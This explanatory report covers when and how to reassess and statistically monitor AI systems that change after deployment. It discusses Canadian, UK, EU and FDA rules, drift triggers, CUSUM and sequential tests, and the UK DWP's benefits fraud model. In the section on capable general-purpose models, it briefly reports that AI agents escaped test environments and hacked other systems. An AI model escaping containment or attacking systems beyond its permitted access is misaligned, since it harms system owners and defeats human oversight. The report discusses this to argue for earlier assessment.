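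People's values can also shift while they are being measured. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 people answered questionnaires about their values before and after conversations. Talking to a language model temporarily moved their priorities towards personal concerns. If a company asked users what mattered to them just after they had used its chatbot, it might record some of the chatbot's influence as their own values. It could reduce this risk by asking beforehand, or again some time later.

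### Asking the people affected

Some organisations put more weight on discussion with affected people than on scores. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls for meaningful engagement throughout a fundamental rights assessment and for benchmarks based on human rights standards. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls it dangerous to reduce the assessment to a checklist. ECNL also recommends consulting affected people or their representatives in every phase, partly to test the assessors' assumptions.

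There are good reasons to involve applicants in choosing measures. If people reasonably disagree about what dignity requires, the officials who run a system have no special authority to settle the question by choosing a metric. Applicants can also report wrongs that nobody thought to count. The visa applicants who described their long waits on Reddit raised a harm that Canada's immigration department had largely passed over in its AIA. Applicants can also help explain a figure. For example, a few conversations might be enough to show that people chose not to appeal because appeals took longer than the delay.

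But consultation has to reach the right people. The AIA asks whether a department has consulted external groups and lists eleven options, including academics, industry, and clients or their representatives. A department could answer yes after speaking only to software companies. The hypothetical agency would do better to pay a dozen applicants, including some who gave up their claims, to spend a day reading real letters and case files with the names removed. They could then write down which ones show people being treated badly and why.

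The main objection is that such judgements are hard to repeat. If this year's panel finds the agency's letters respectful and next year's finds them demeaning, the letters may have become worse, but the second panel may also have been stricter, or public standards may have changed. Feasibility is another problem. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats feasibility, including time, money and the burden on evaluators, as a criterion for good measurement alongside validity and reliability. A full panel after every quarterly retraining would probably not be feasible, whereas the agency could count successful appeals every week.

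The agency might therefore miss a gradual decline without repeatable measures, but it might spend years tracking the wrong thing if it chooses those measures without deliberation. It can use applicants' judgements to choose its proxies and then collect the same figures every quarter. If a later panel decides that a proxy is misleading, the agency should keep calculating it for a while alongside its replacement, so that nobody mistakes the effect of switching measures for a change in the system.

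The agency can make the panels easier to compare by giving each new one some of the files that the previous panel judged. If the new panel agrees with the old verdicts but finds more to criticise in recent letters, the letters have probably become worse. If it also judges the old letters more harshly, its standards are stricter. That may only reflect who was on the panel, but it could also mean that the agency's original assessment accepted treatment that people no longer consider respectful.

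## Deciding when to assess again

A panel of applicants can't judge every retrained version of the benefits model, so the invented agency needs a rule for when to repeat the full assessment. It could reassess at fixed intervals. It could set triggers, which are events or crossed limits that require a new assessment. Or its assessors could approve certain changes in advance, so that the agency reassesses only when a change falls outside the plan. Most official rules mix these approaches, but they differ on when a change is a routine update and when it creates a new system.

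### The case for each rule

Scheduled reviews take place even if nobody has noticed a problem. Someone who reviews the system every January may discover that staff have begun using the rankings for another purpose, even though the agency has not released a new version. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether a review took place. Choosing the interval is difficult because a system such as the US veterans' risk score can be stable for two years and then drift within one.

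Triggers focus effort on the times when something has happened. This might be an event, such as a new use, data source or supplier, or a measure crossing a limit, such as a rise of two percentage points in an error rate. But triggers catch only what someone thought to list or measure. The agency would never have learned about group B from a limit on the overall error rate, for example. Someone also has to decide whether an event is important enough to count, and that person is often on the team that would have to do the extra work.

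Approval in advance has an ethical as well as a practical argument for it. If a new law on seasonal earnings makes the model wrong, the agency ought to retrain it quickly. A compulsory three-month assessment would leave applicants with a version known to be faulty, whereas an approved plan would let the agency correct it within days. The drawback is that assessors have to judge versions that don't exist yet, so they can approve a procedure and set limits on the results but can't examine the results.

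### Significant changes in Canada and UK defence

Canada's directive requires departments to review their AIAs on a schedule and to reassess after a significant modification. The Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope gives examples of changes that are and are not significant.

| Significant modification | Not a significant modification |
|---|---|
| Upgrading what the system can analyse or how it functions | Regular maintenance |
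| Changing the population of clients it affects | Retraining that doesn't significantly affect its analytical capabilities or functioning |
| Using it for a related service | Security patches |
| Using it for a different service, perhaps in another department | Moving it to different hosting |

The government wrote these lists to show when a system older than the directive loses its exemption. They also matter for newer systems, where the department may have to revise its privacy assessment and legal advice as well as the AIA.

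Exempting minor retraining is sensible, because many new versions treat people almost exactly as the old ones did. But a department can't know that a retraining was minor until it has tested the new version, including on the groups most at risk, so the exemption is safe only after that test. The guide doesn't define "significantly" or specify whether to compare a new version with the previous one or with the one in the published AIA.

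The entry about populations also misses changes that nobody chose to make. It would clearly apply if the invented agency opened its programme to students. But a factory closure could bring in just as many unfamiliar applicants, and only the scheduled review or monitoring would catch that.

Two other parts of the guide are stricter. A pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so the agency couldn't put off the assessment until full launch by first trying the system on a few hundred applicants. The guide also places triage by machine-defined criteria within the directive's scope, which undermines the argument that the benefits model needs no AIA because it only assigns applicants to a queue.

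The UK's Ministry of Defence uses a similar mixture. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a discussion aid for its project teams, lists three occasions for an assessment: the start of a project, a significant change, and continuing review. The ministry's defence laboratory, Dstl, helped to create the aid. The binding policy is a separate document, JSP 936.

The examples of significant change include moving a system from non-operational to operational use, deploying it somewhere with different legal or ethical implications, and adding new learning capabilities in an update. Under that test, the invented agency would have to reassess if it replaced quarterly retraining with automatic learning, which would not have changed its impact level in Canada's questionnaire. But the aid sets no interval for continuing reviews, so a project team could satisfy its wording with reviews that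 are years apart.

### The EU's continuing duties and postponed dates

The EU AI Act's main lifecycle duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 9 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to manage its risks continuously throughout its life and to review that work regularly. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after launch to check whether it still complies, and neither duty depends on a triggering event.

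European standards bodies are working out what Article 9 means in practice. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that drafters finalised a draft standard on AI risk management in December, and that it then went to the European Commission. The draft covers the entire lifecycle and includes risks to fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. Its revised scope was still awaiting approval at the time of the newsletter.

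Public authorities and certain other deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system) have a separate duty to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. According to *Article 27* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, this duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It must update the information if it "considers" that any of the required elements has changed, such as the groups affected, the specific risks of harm or the arrangements for complaints.

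That verb makes the trigger weak, because an agency that never measured group B's errors separately would have no reason to think its assessment was out of date. An agency could also update one element without asking whether the system as a whole was still acceptable.

The European Commission published a draft template for this assessment on 16 November 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments and asks deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the authorities of their results. The Commission also plans an automated online version, which would make updates easier. It could also remind deployers to update their assessments, which would partly make up for the weak trigger.

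These duties will start later than the EU first planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The adopted text is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Comments close on the draft rights-assessment template |
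| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring after launch |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as benefits and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission will publish a voluntary one with its guidance, three months before the first providers need it. Providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations, but outsiders may find it harder to compare providers' plans.

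If a system is already in use when the rules start, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the invented agency were in the EU and launched its model before December 2027, it could retrain the model about ten times before the requirements applied, unless a retraining counted as a significant design change. The agency would also have a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would treat applicants better.

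### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A substantial modification has heavier consequences than an outdated entry in a rights assessment. The provider must put the system through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces the definition of a substantial modification as a change after launch that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Omnibus did not change this definition, and the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying it.

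The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial change, even if the same organisation goes on using the system. For most of the listed uses, including benefits, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so it decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system complies.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a model that adjusts itself after every application better than it fits the benefits model, which staff retrain each quarter. But the agency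 may not need the exception, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

The harder problem is how much detail a plan needs. "We will retrain the model every quarter" gives a timetable but doesn't limit how retraining may affect group B. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), interprets the exception more narrowly, allowing performance to change without a new assessment only within the limits set in the original risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks.

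The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about unplanned changes. The preamble refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition refers to one that does affect it. The preamble's version is better to follow, because a provider can't be sure that retraining hasn't affected compliance until it has tested the retrained system.

CERRE illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, adds data from performance reviews and attendance records, and has it analyse video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them, because they give the system a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function.

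Other versions of the example are much less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- Without touching the code or the training data, it changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The supplier replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

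Changing a cut-off can affect many people, though it may look like the most trivial of these changes. If the invented agency changed its cut-off so that the model sent 30% of applications to the slower queue instead of 26%, another 400 people each quarter would wait for closer checks. An agency that reassessed only after retraining or new software would miss this change.

Providers also have an incentive to describe their plans broadly. As CERRE points out, the scope of the initial assessment determines how much reassessment is required later. A provider that describes every imaginable update in its first assessment could avoid most later ones. Assessors should therefore ask for evidence about the whole range of changes a plan allows, and refuse to approve the untested parts.

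CERRE argues that routine changes should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The paper's author, Daniel Schnurr, wrote in a personal capacity, but the series it belongs to received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from lighter rules. The argument is still good, because a rule that made every correction expensive would keep faulty versions in use. The burden of reassessment may also be smaller than it sounds, since EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't change.

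A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must carry out the new assessment, often without knowing how the original worked. To address this, the Omnibus requires the first provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the first provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

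### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to medical devices that contain AI in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change is subject to the usual rules, which may require a new application.

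The invented agency could write a similar plan for its benefits model. The plan might permit quarterly retraining on the last two years of applications, with the same inputs and use. Before each release, officials would test the new version on old applications whose correct queue they already knew. The agency would release it only if the error rate for each group was no higher than 12%. If a version failed, the old one would stay in service while the assessors investigated.

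Such a plan is much more useful than a promise to retrain, because someone other than the developers can check whether a new version meets its limits. But the limits cover only what the agency chose to test. A version that passed could still give applicants explanations that are harder to understand. The old version might also be getting worse, so keeping it in service is not always the cautious choice.

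A plan can also miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its estimates no longer mean the same thing as those used to test the other two systems, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. In the benefits case, a fraud team that used the queue rankings could have the same problem after an approved retraining.

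European manufacturers of medical devices have less certainty about when to reassess. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the combined effect of the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules as unclear for devices that keep learning. The AI Act exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but the device must also satisfy the medical device rules.

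### Small changes that add up

Triggers and change plans can both fail if an organisation compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose the agency has promised a new assessment whenever group B's error rate rises by at least two percentage points. The rate is 10% at launch and rises by 1.5 points at each of six quarterly retrainings. It reaches 19% without triggering an assessment, because each rise is below the threshold.

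| Retraining | Group B's error rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the assessed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 13.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 14.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 16.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 17.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 | 19.0% | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |

If the agency compares each version only with the one before it, the trigger never fires, even though the total rise is nine points. Measuring the rise from the assessed baseline, the version described in the last full assessment, makes the trigger fire at the second retraining. A yearly review would also find the problem, but later. For a model launched in January, the review the following January would come after three retrained versions, when group B's error rate had already reached 14.5%.

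The choice makes a large difference to applicants. If the agency tested each version before release, rejected the second and kept the first, and the first stayed at 11.5%, the model would make 90 extra errors about group B over the six quarters instead of 315.

Measuring against the baseline isn't enough if the baseline keeps moving. Assessors might decide after the second retraining that 13% was tolerable and make that version the new baseline. The trigger would fire again at the fourth and sixth retrainings, and each time they might accept the three-point rise for the same reasons as before. The agency should also compare each version with the launch figures, or set a ceiling that the assessors can't raise by themselves. A ceiling of 15% would have stopped the fourth version.

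CERRE recognises that many small updates could make the rule on substantial modifications meaningless. It suggests a periodic "backstop" review of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the burden on providers. Where there is a figure to compare, checking it against the baseline at every update is cheaper and faster. The periodic review is more useful for gradual changes that nobody has measured. For example, if the agency shortened its decision letters a little each quarter, a reviewer comparing the first letter with the latest might find that the explanation had disappeared.

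To use a trigger for group B, the agency also has to know who belongs to group B. The Omnibus allows, but doesn't require, deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The agency should therefore keep a count of each version's errors by group, with nothing that identifies individuals. Otherwise, it could lose the baseline when it deletes the data.

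In the example, the agency knows each error rate exactly. In practice the measured rates would vary by chance, so the agency would have to test whether a two-point trigger gave too many false alarms.

### Why the most capable models need assessment during development

A model for sorting benefit applications has one intended purpose, which gives assessors a baseline for judging later changes. As CERRE points out, general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that people use for almost anything, usually have no such baseline. Assessors can't wait for a change of purpose in a system that never had a definite one. For the most capable general-purpose models, it makes more sense to watch for new abilities, which can appear during training.

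People can also be at risk before a release. A developer's own staff may use a new model for months, thieves may try to steal it, and testers often give it tools that let it act on other computers. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An assessment just before release would have come too late to protect the owners of those systems.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow its safety chapter choose trigger points in advance, which can be a length of time, an amount of computing power used in training, or a stage of development, and carry out lighter evaluations when they reach them. Before release, they carry out a full assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must later update the report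 if new evidence seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risks.

Early evaluations are more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. A half-trained model may fail a test of hacking ability and pass it easily after further training, so failing the test justifies continuing only until the next trigger point. If the model passes, the developer can tighten security, keep the model away from the internet or stop training, all of which are easier before the developer has promised the model to customers.

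The law supports this early start less strongly than the code does. CERRE explains that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can test in those conditions if they have a plan, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. The Act has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models.

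It is also unclear when a test becomes a release. Developers often give some users a new version and compare its results with those of the old one. If this counts as research, people may depend on a version before anyone has finished assessing it, but if every such test counts as a release, developers may test less and find faults later. Canada's rule for pilots is easier to apply because it depends on whether the outputs affect real clients, at least when a system makes or supports decisions about identifiable people.

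The code deals mainly with severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A developer could follow it carefully without learning whether its model omits important details when summarising benefit applicants' letters. If the invented agency used such a model for this task, it would need to make each new version from the supplier one of its own triggers for reassessment, and it would need the supplier to announce each version. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. An EU agency that built its own system could use that agreement to demand notice before each change.

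## Detecting a change in risk from operating data

To use the two-point trigger, officials would have to estimate group B's error rate from the applications they have time to check. With a small sample, they could miss a real decline in the model or start a full assessment unnecessarily.

### Setting up the comparison

Monitoring starts with a record of the assessed baseline, including the model's version, its data, how staff use its outputs and the figures the assessors relied on. The agency then chooses indicators of the model's inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards, and calculates them separately for each group. Before launch, it also decides how large a change would matter, how many cases officials will check and how often they will test. If it waits until after a bad quarter, the team that runs the model will be tempted to choose a lenient threshold.

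The invented agency might use these indicators:

| Indicator | Kind | Assessed baseline | When the agency knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of applications | Input | 10% | The same day |
| Share of group B sent to the slower queue | Output | 26% | The same day |
| Share of group B in the wrong queue | Output, compared with the right answer | 10% | After officials check the file |
| Delay for honest applicants in the slower queue | Outcome | 6 weeks | When the delay ends |
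| Unjustified delays corrected on appeal | Outcome | 3.3% | After an eight-week appeal |

The output figures could stay the same while the agency treated people worse. If a staff shortage lengthened the delay from six weeks to ten, the model would still sort every application in the same way, but the 80 people in group B whom it delays without good reason each quarter would each wait four more weeks, or 320 weeks in total.

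Even advocates of monitoring outcomes can confuse them with outputs. CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, a catalogue entry for a tool that checks systems during use, gives a navigation system's recommended route as an example of an outcome, but the route is an output. The outcome would be whether the driver arrived safely, or whether the route sent lorries past a school. Two products on the entry's list of known uses, AWS SageMaker's monitor and Qualdo, check for bias drift, poor data and model drift, none of which measures what happens to people.

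In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an organisation first test whether the data have changed, then test whether the model performs worse, and then identify which groups are affected. This order saves work, but the invented agency would stop before checking group B if its performance test covered only overall accuracy. They therefore also propose testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after launch in only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

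An organisation may need separate indicators for different values. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) lists "control of dynamics" as a separate risk area under fairness, transparency and reliability, with its own measures during operation.

### How many cases to check

Suppose group B's error rate rises from 10% to 13% after two quarters. Officials check a random sample of the group's applications and use a one-sided 5% test. They raise an alarm only if the sample's error rate is so high that a true rate of 10% would produce one at least that high no more than 5% of the time.

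With 1,000 cases, chance variation in the measured rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The alarm limit is about 11.6%, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline. If the true error rate is 13%, the measured rate will exceed that limit about 91% of the time. With 100 cases, the limit rises to 14.9%, above the true rate of 13%. Officials would then catch the change only about 28% of the time. These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for samples as small as 100.

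Since group B submits only 1,000 applications a quarter, officials would have to check all of them to have a 91% chance of detecting the change. The same number of checks would cover one in nine of group A's applications. Checking the same share of each group's applications therefore protects small groups less.

The two-point trigger instead fires whenever the measured error rate reaches 12%, however small the sample. Dolin and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, which requires good evidence that performance has declined by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. With a two-point tolerance, the agency would have to show at the 5% significance level that the true error rate was above 12%. The table compares the three rules.

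| Rule | Cases checked | Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm at 10% | Chance of an alarm at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of any rise | 1,000 | 11.6% | 5% | 91% |
| Measured rise of two points | 1,000 | 12.0% | 1.8% | 83% |
| Evidence of a rise above two points | 1,000 | 13.7% | Under 0.01% | 26% |
| Evidence of any rise | 100 | 14.9% | 5% | 28% |
| Measured rise of two points | 100 | 12.0% | 25% | 62% |
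| Evidence of a rise above two points | 100 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 10% |

The two-point trigger works well with 1,000 cases, but with 100 it would fire in about 25% of quarters even if nothing had changed. The strictest rule almost never wastes officials' time but usually fails to detect a rise to 13%. Choosing a rule is partly an ethical decision, because false alarms cost the agency money and missed changes leave applicants waiting for weeks.

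All these figures are correct only if the 10% baseline is exact. If the assessors had estimated it from 1,000 cases, the chance of detecting the rise with another 1,000 would fall from 91% to about 68%. An agency that tests fewer cases at launch therefore makes every later comparison less reliable.

### Testing again every month

More frequent tests can catch a problem sooner, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the agency runs 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

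$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

There is no standard interval between checks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, lists the right frequency as an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to check a fraud model for fairness every week, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. If each weekly check were an independent test at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

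The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 12 tests, but this makes real changes harder to detect. Group B submits about 333 applications a month. If officials checked them all, the correction would lower the chance of detecting a rise to 13% in a given month from about 56% to 23%.

Testing many groups and indicators creates the same problem. Twenty monthly tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm a month on average. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that limit the expected proportion of alarms that are false. These usually miss fewer real changes than dividing the 5% equally among the tests. False alarms are also a bigger problem than they used to be. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that older monitoring methods often set off cheap, automatic retraining, whereas modern models can be difficult and expensive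 to adapt.

### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A separate test each month ignores the months before it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up, which makes it good at detecting small or gradual changes, as JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to statistical software, explains. For a rise in errors, the rule is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k),$$

with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. Here xₜ is the error rate measured in month t, and μ₀ is the assessed baseline. The allowance k is the amount by which a month can exceed the baseline without adding to the total. Sₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and can't fall below it, and h is the alarm limit.

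Suppose the agency sets k at 0.8 percentage points and h at 5 points. It launches the model in January and retrains it in April and July. The true error rate for group B is 10% in the first quarter, 11.5% in the second and 13% in the third.

| Month | Measured error rate | Change in total before the zero floor | Running total Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9.6% | −1.2 | 0 |
| February | 11.1% | +0.3 | 0.3 |
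| March | 9.3% | −1.5 | 0 |
| April | 11.1% | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| May | 12.0% | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| June | 11.4% | +0.6 | 2.1 |
| July | 12.3% | +1.5 | 3.6 |
| August | 12.6% | +1.8 | 5.4 |

The chart raises an alarm in August. A separate test each month at the 5% significance level would have missed the change, because the limit for 333 cases is 12.7%. A quarterly test would have narrowly missed it in June and probably caught it at the end of September.

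In these examples, k is about half a standard deviation of the monthly rate, which is the usual setting according to the statistical software company SigmaXL. This makes the chart quick to detect a shift of about one standard deviation. To choose h, an agency can compare average run lengths, the average number of samples before an alarm. SAS, another software company, advises that the run length should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift.

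SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that, for a series of separate tests, the average run between false alarms is one divided by the false-alarm rate. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore give a false alarm about once every 20 months. By a standard approximation, the invented agency's CUSUM chart would give one roughly every ten years. The chart would take about three months on average to detect a sudden rise to 13%, and about seven to detect a rise to 11.5%. A monthly test with equally rare false alarms would detect the larger rise almost as quickly but would take about 12 months to detect the smaller one.

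An agency could raise h to SigmaXL's default of five standard deviations, or about 8 points here. False alarms would be about 70 years apart, but detecting a rise to 13% would take a little over four months. That seems a poor trade-off for a model that changes every three months.

JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes starting the total above zero. This head start makes the chart respond faster to a fault that is present from the beginning, and has little effect on the run length if there is no fault. The agency could use a head start after every retraining, when a new fault is most likely, and keep the original baseline so that small rises still add up.

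### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, however high its limit. Other sequential tests cap the chance of ever giving one, even if officials check the results every day. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes tests of this kind that are designed to give an alarm only when a change in the data makes a model substantially worse.

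One way to build a sequential test is to imagine betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The agency starts with £1. Whenever it finds an error in a group B application, it multiplies the money by 1.3, which is 13% divided by 10%. Whenever it finds a correct result, it multiplies the money by about 0.967, which is 87% divided by 90%. If the true error rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

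(0.10 × 1.3) + (0.90 × 0.967) ≈ 1.

Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. The agency can therefore check after every application, raise an alarm at £20, and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the true rate is 13% from the start, the £1 will grow to £20 after about 650 cases on average.

The betting test is slow to detect a change that comes late. After an uneventful year of about 4,000 group B applications, the agency would typically have lost almost all its imaginary money. If the error rate then rose to 13%, it would need roughly 3,700 more cases to get back to £1. A running average has a similar problem, since 12 months at 10% followed by three at 13% average only 10.6%. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero. An agency that prefers the betting test could start a new one with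 each retrained version, but it would then have to divide the 5% among the versions.

All of these methods detect large declines faster than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one sequential method, the expected delay is shorter when the harmful change is larger. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but less so about small ones that affect people for years.

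### Monitoring a real benefits model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Flagged requests are referred to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often an employee then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 1 means that a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

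| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Rate of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
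| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP used 95% confidence intervals to test whether differences could be due to chance, and called a difference "notable" only if the ratio fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. It needs both rules because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample. For example, the higher referral rate for people aged 25 to 34 was significant but not notable. The figure of 49.24 needs caution because it comes from a small group, with people aged 66 and over making up only 0.1% of the cases.

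DWP's method of combining the two ratios is less convincing. It treats a group's results as good if both ratios are on the same side of 1, so couples passed. But the model's referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be right as its referrals of single claimants. Checks on couples therefore found much less fraud for each honest claimant they delayed.

Non-UK nationals show the reverse pattern, with referrals about as accurate as those of UK nationals but far more frequent, so the model wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of their requests. DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies for age and nationality, while continuing to use it. In *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the National Audit Office, which audits UK government departments, describes older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred.

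The department also measured an outcome, the delay to advances that the model flagged and an employee then approved. The median delay was one day, which is much less harmful than the invented agency's six weeks, though a median would not show whether a few people waited far longer.

The published analyses make it hard to tell whether the model has become fairer. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an internal analysis in February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment warns that its figures for couples and reported illness can't stand in for marital status and disability, so readers can't safely compare the two analyses. DWP would have to calculate the same measures each year to show a trend.

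The thresholds for action are also vague. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the algorithm with the same title as the assessment, says that the department retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance" or if it finds statistical disparities. The record gives no figure for either, and DWP withholds details such as the model's version and how often staff use it. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives none and states that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That may be consistent with using a model to select advances for review, but the answer doesn't help outsiders check for drift.

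The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined confidential information from DWP and visited the department. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it concluded that the safeguards were effective and that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is useful evidence, but a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input, as the referral rates show.

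### When the right answers are late or missing

If officials take three months to establish which queue an application belonged in, the invented agency's August alarm will be delayed until November. With quarterly retraining, officials would judge each version only after the agency had replaced it. Simple cases also tend to finish first, so the figures for the latest months may look too good at first and then get worse as harder cases finish. The agency can reduce this error by comparing every month's figures at the same age, such as 90 days after application.

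*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predicted answers to supplement a smaller number of real ones. Suppose a second model predicts that 9% of group B's applications are in the wrong queue. Officials check 100 of those applications at random and find 13 errors where the model had predicted nine, so the agency raises its estimate by four percentage points, to 13%. If the predictions are good, the corrected estimate varies less by chance than an error rate based on the 100 cases alone.

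*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that doesn't need real answers after launch. The method estimates the error in each new case and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold in significantly more cases than before. It could catch an influx of unfamiliar applicants but would probably miss the effect of the new law on seasonal earnings.

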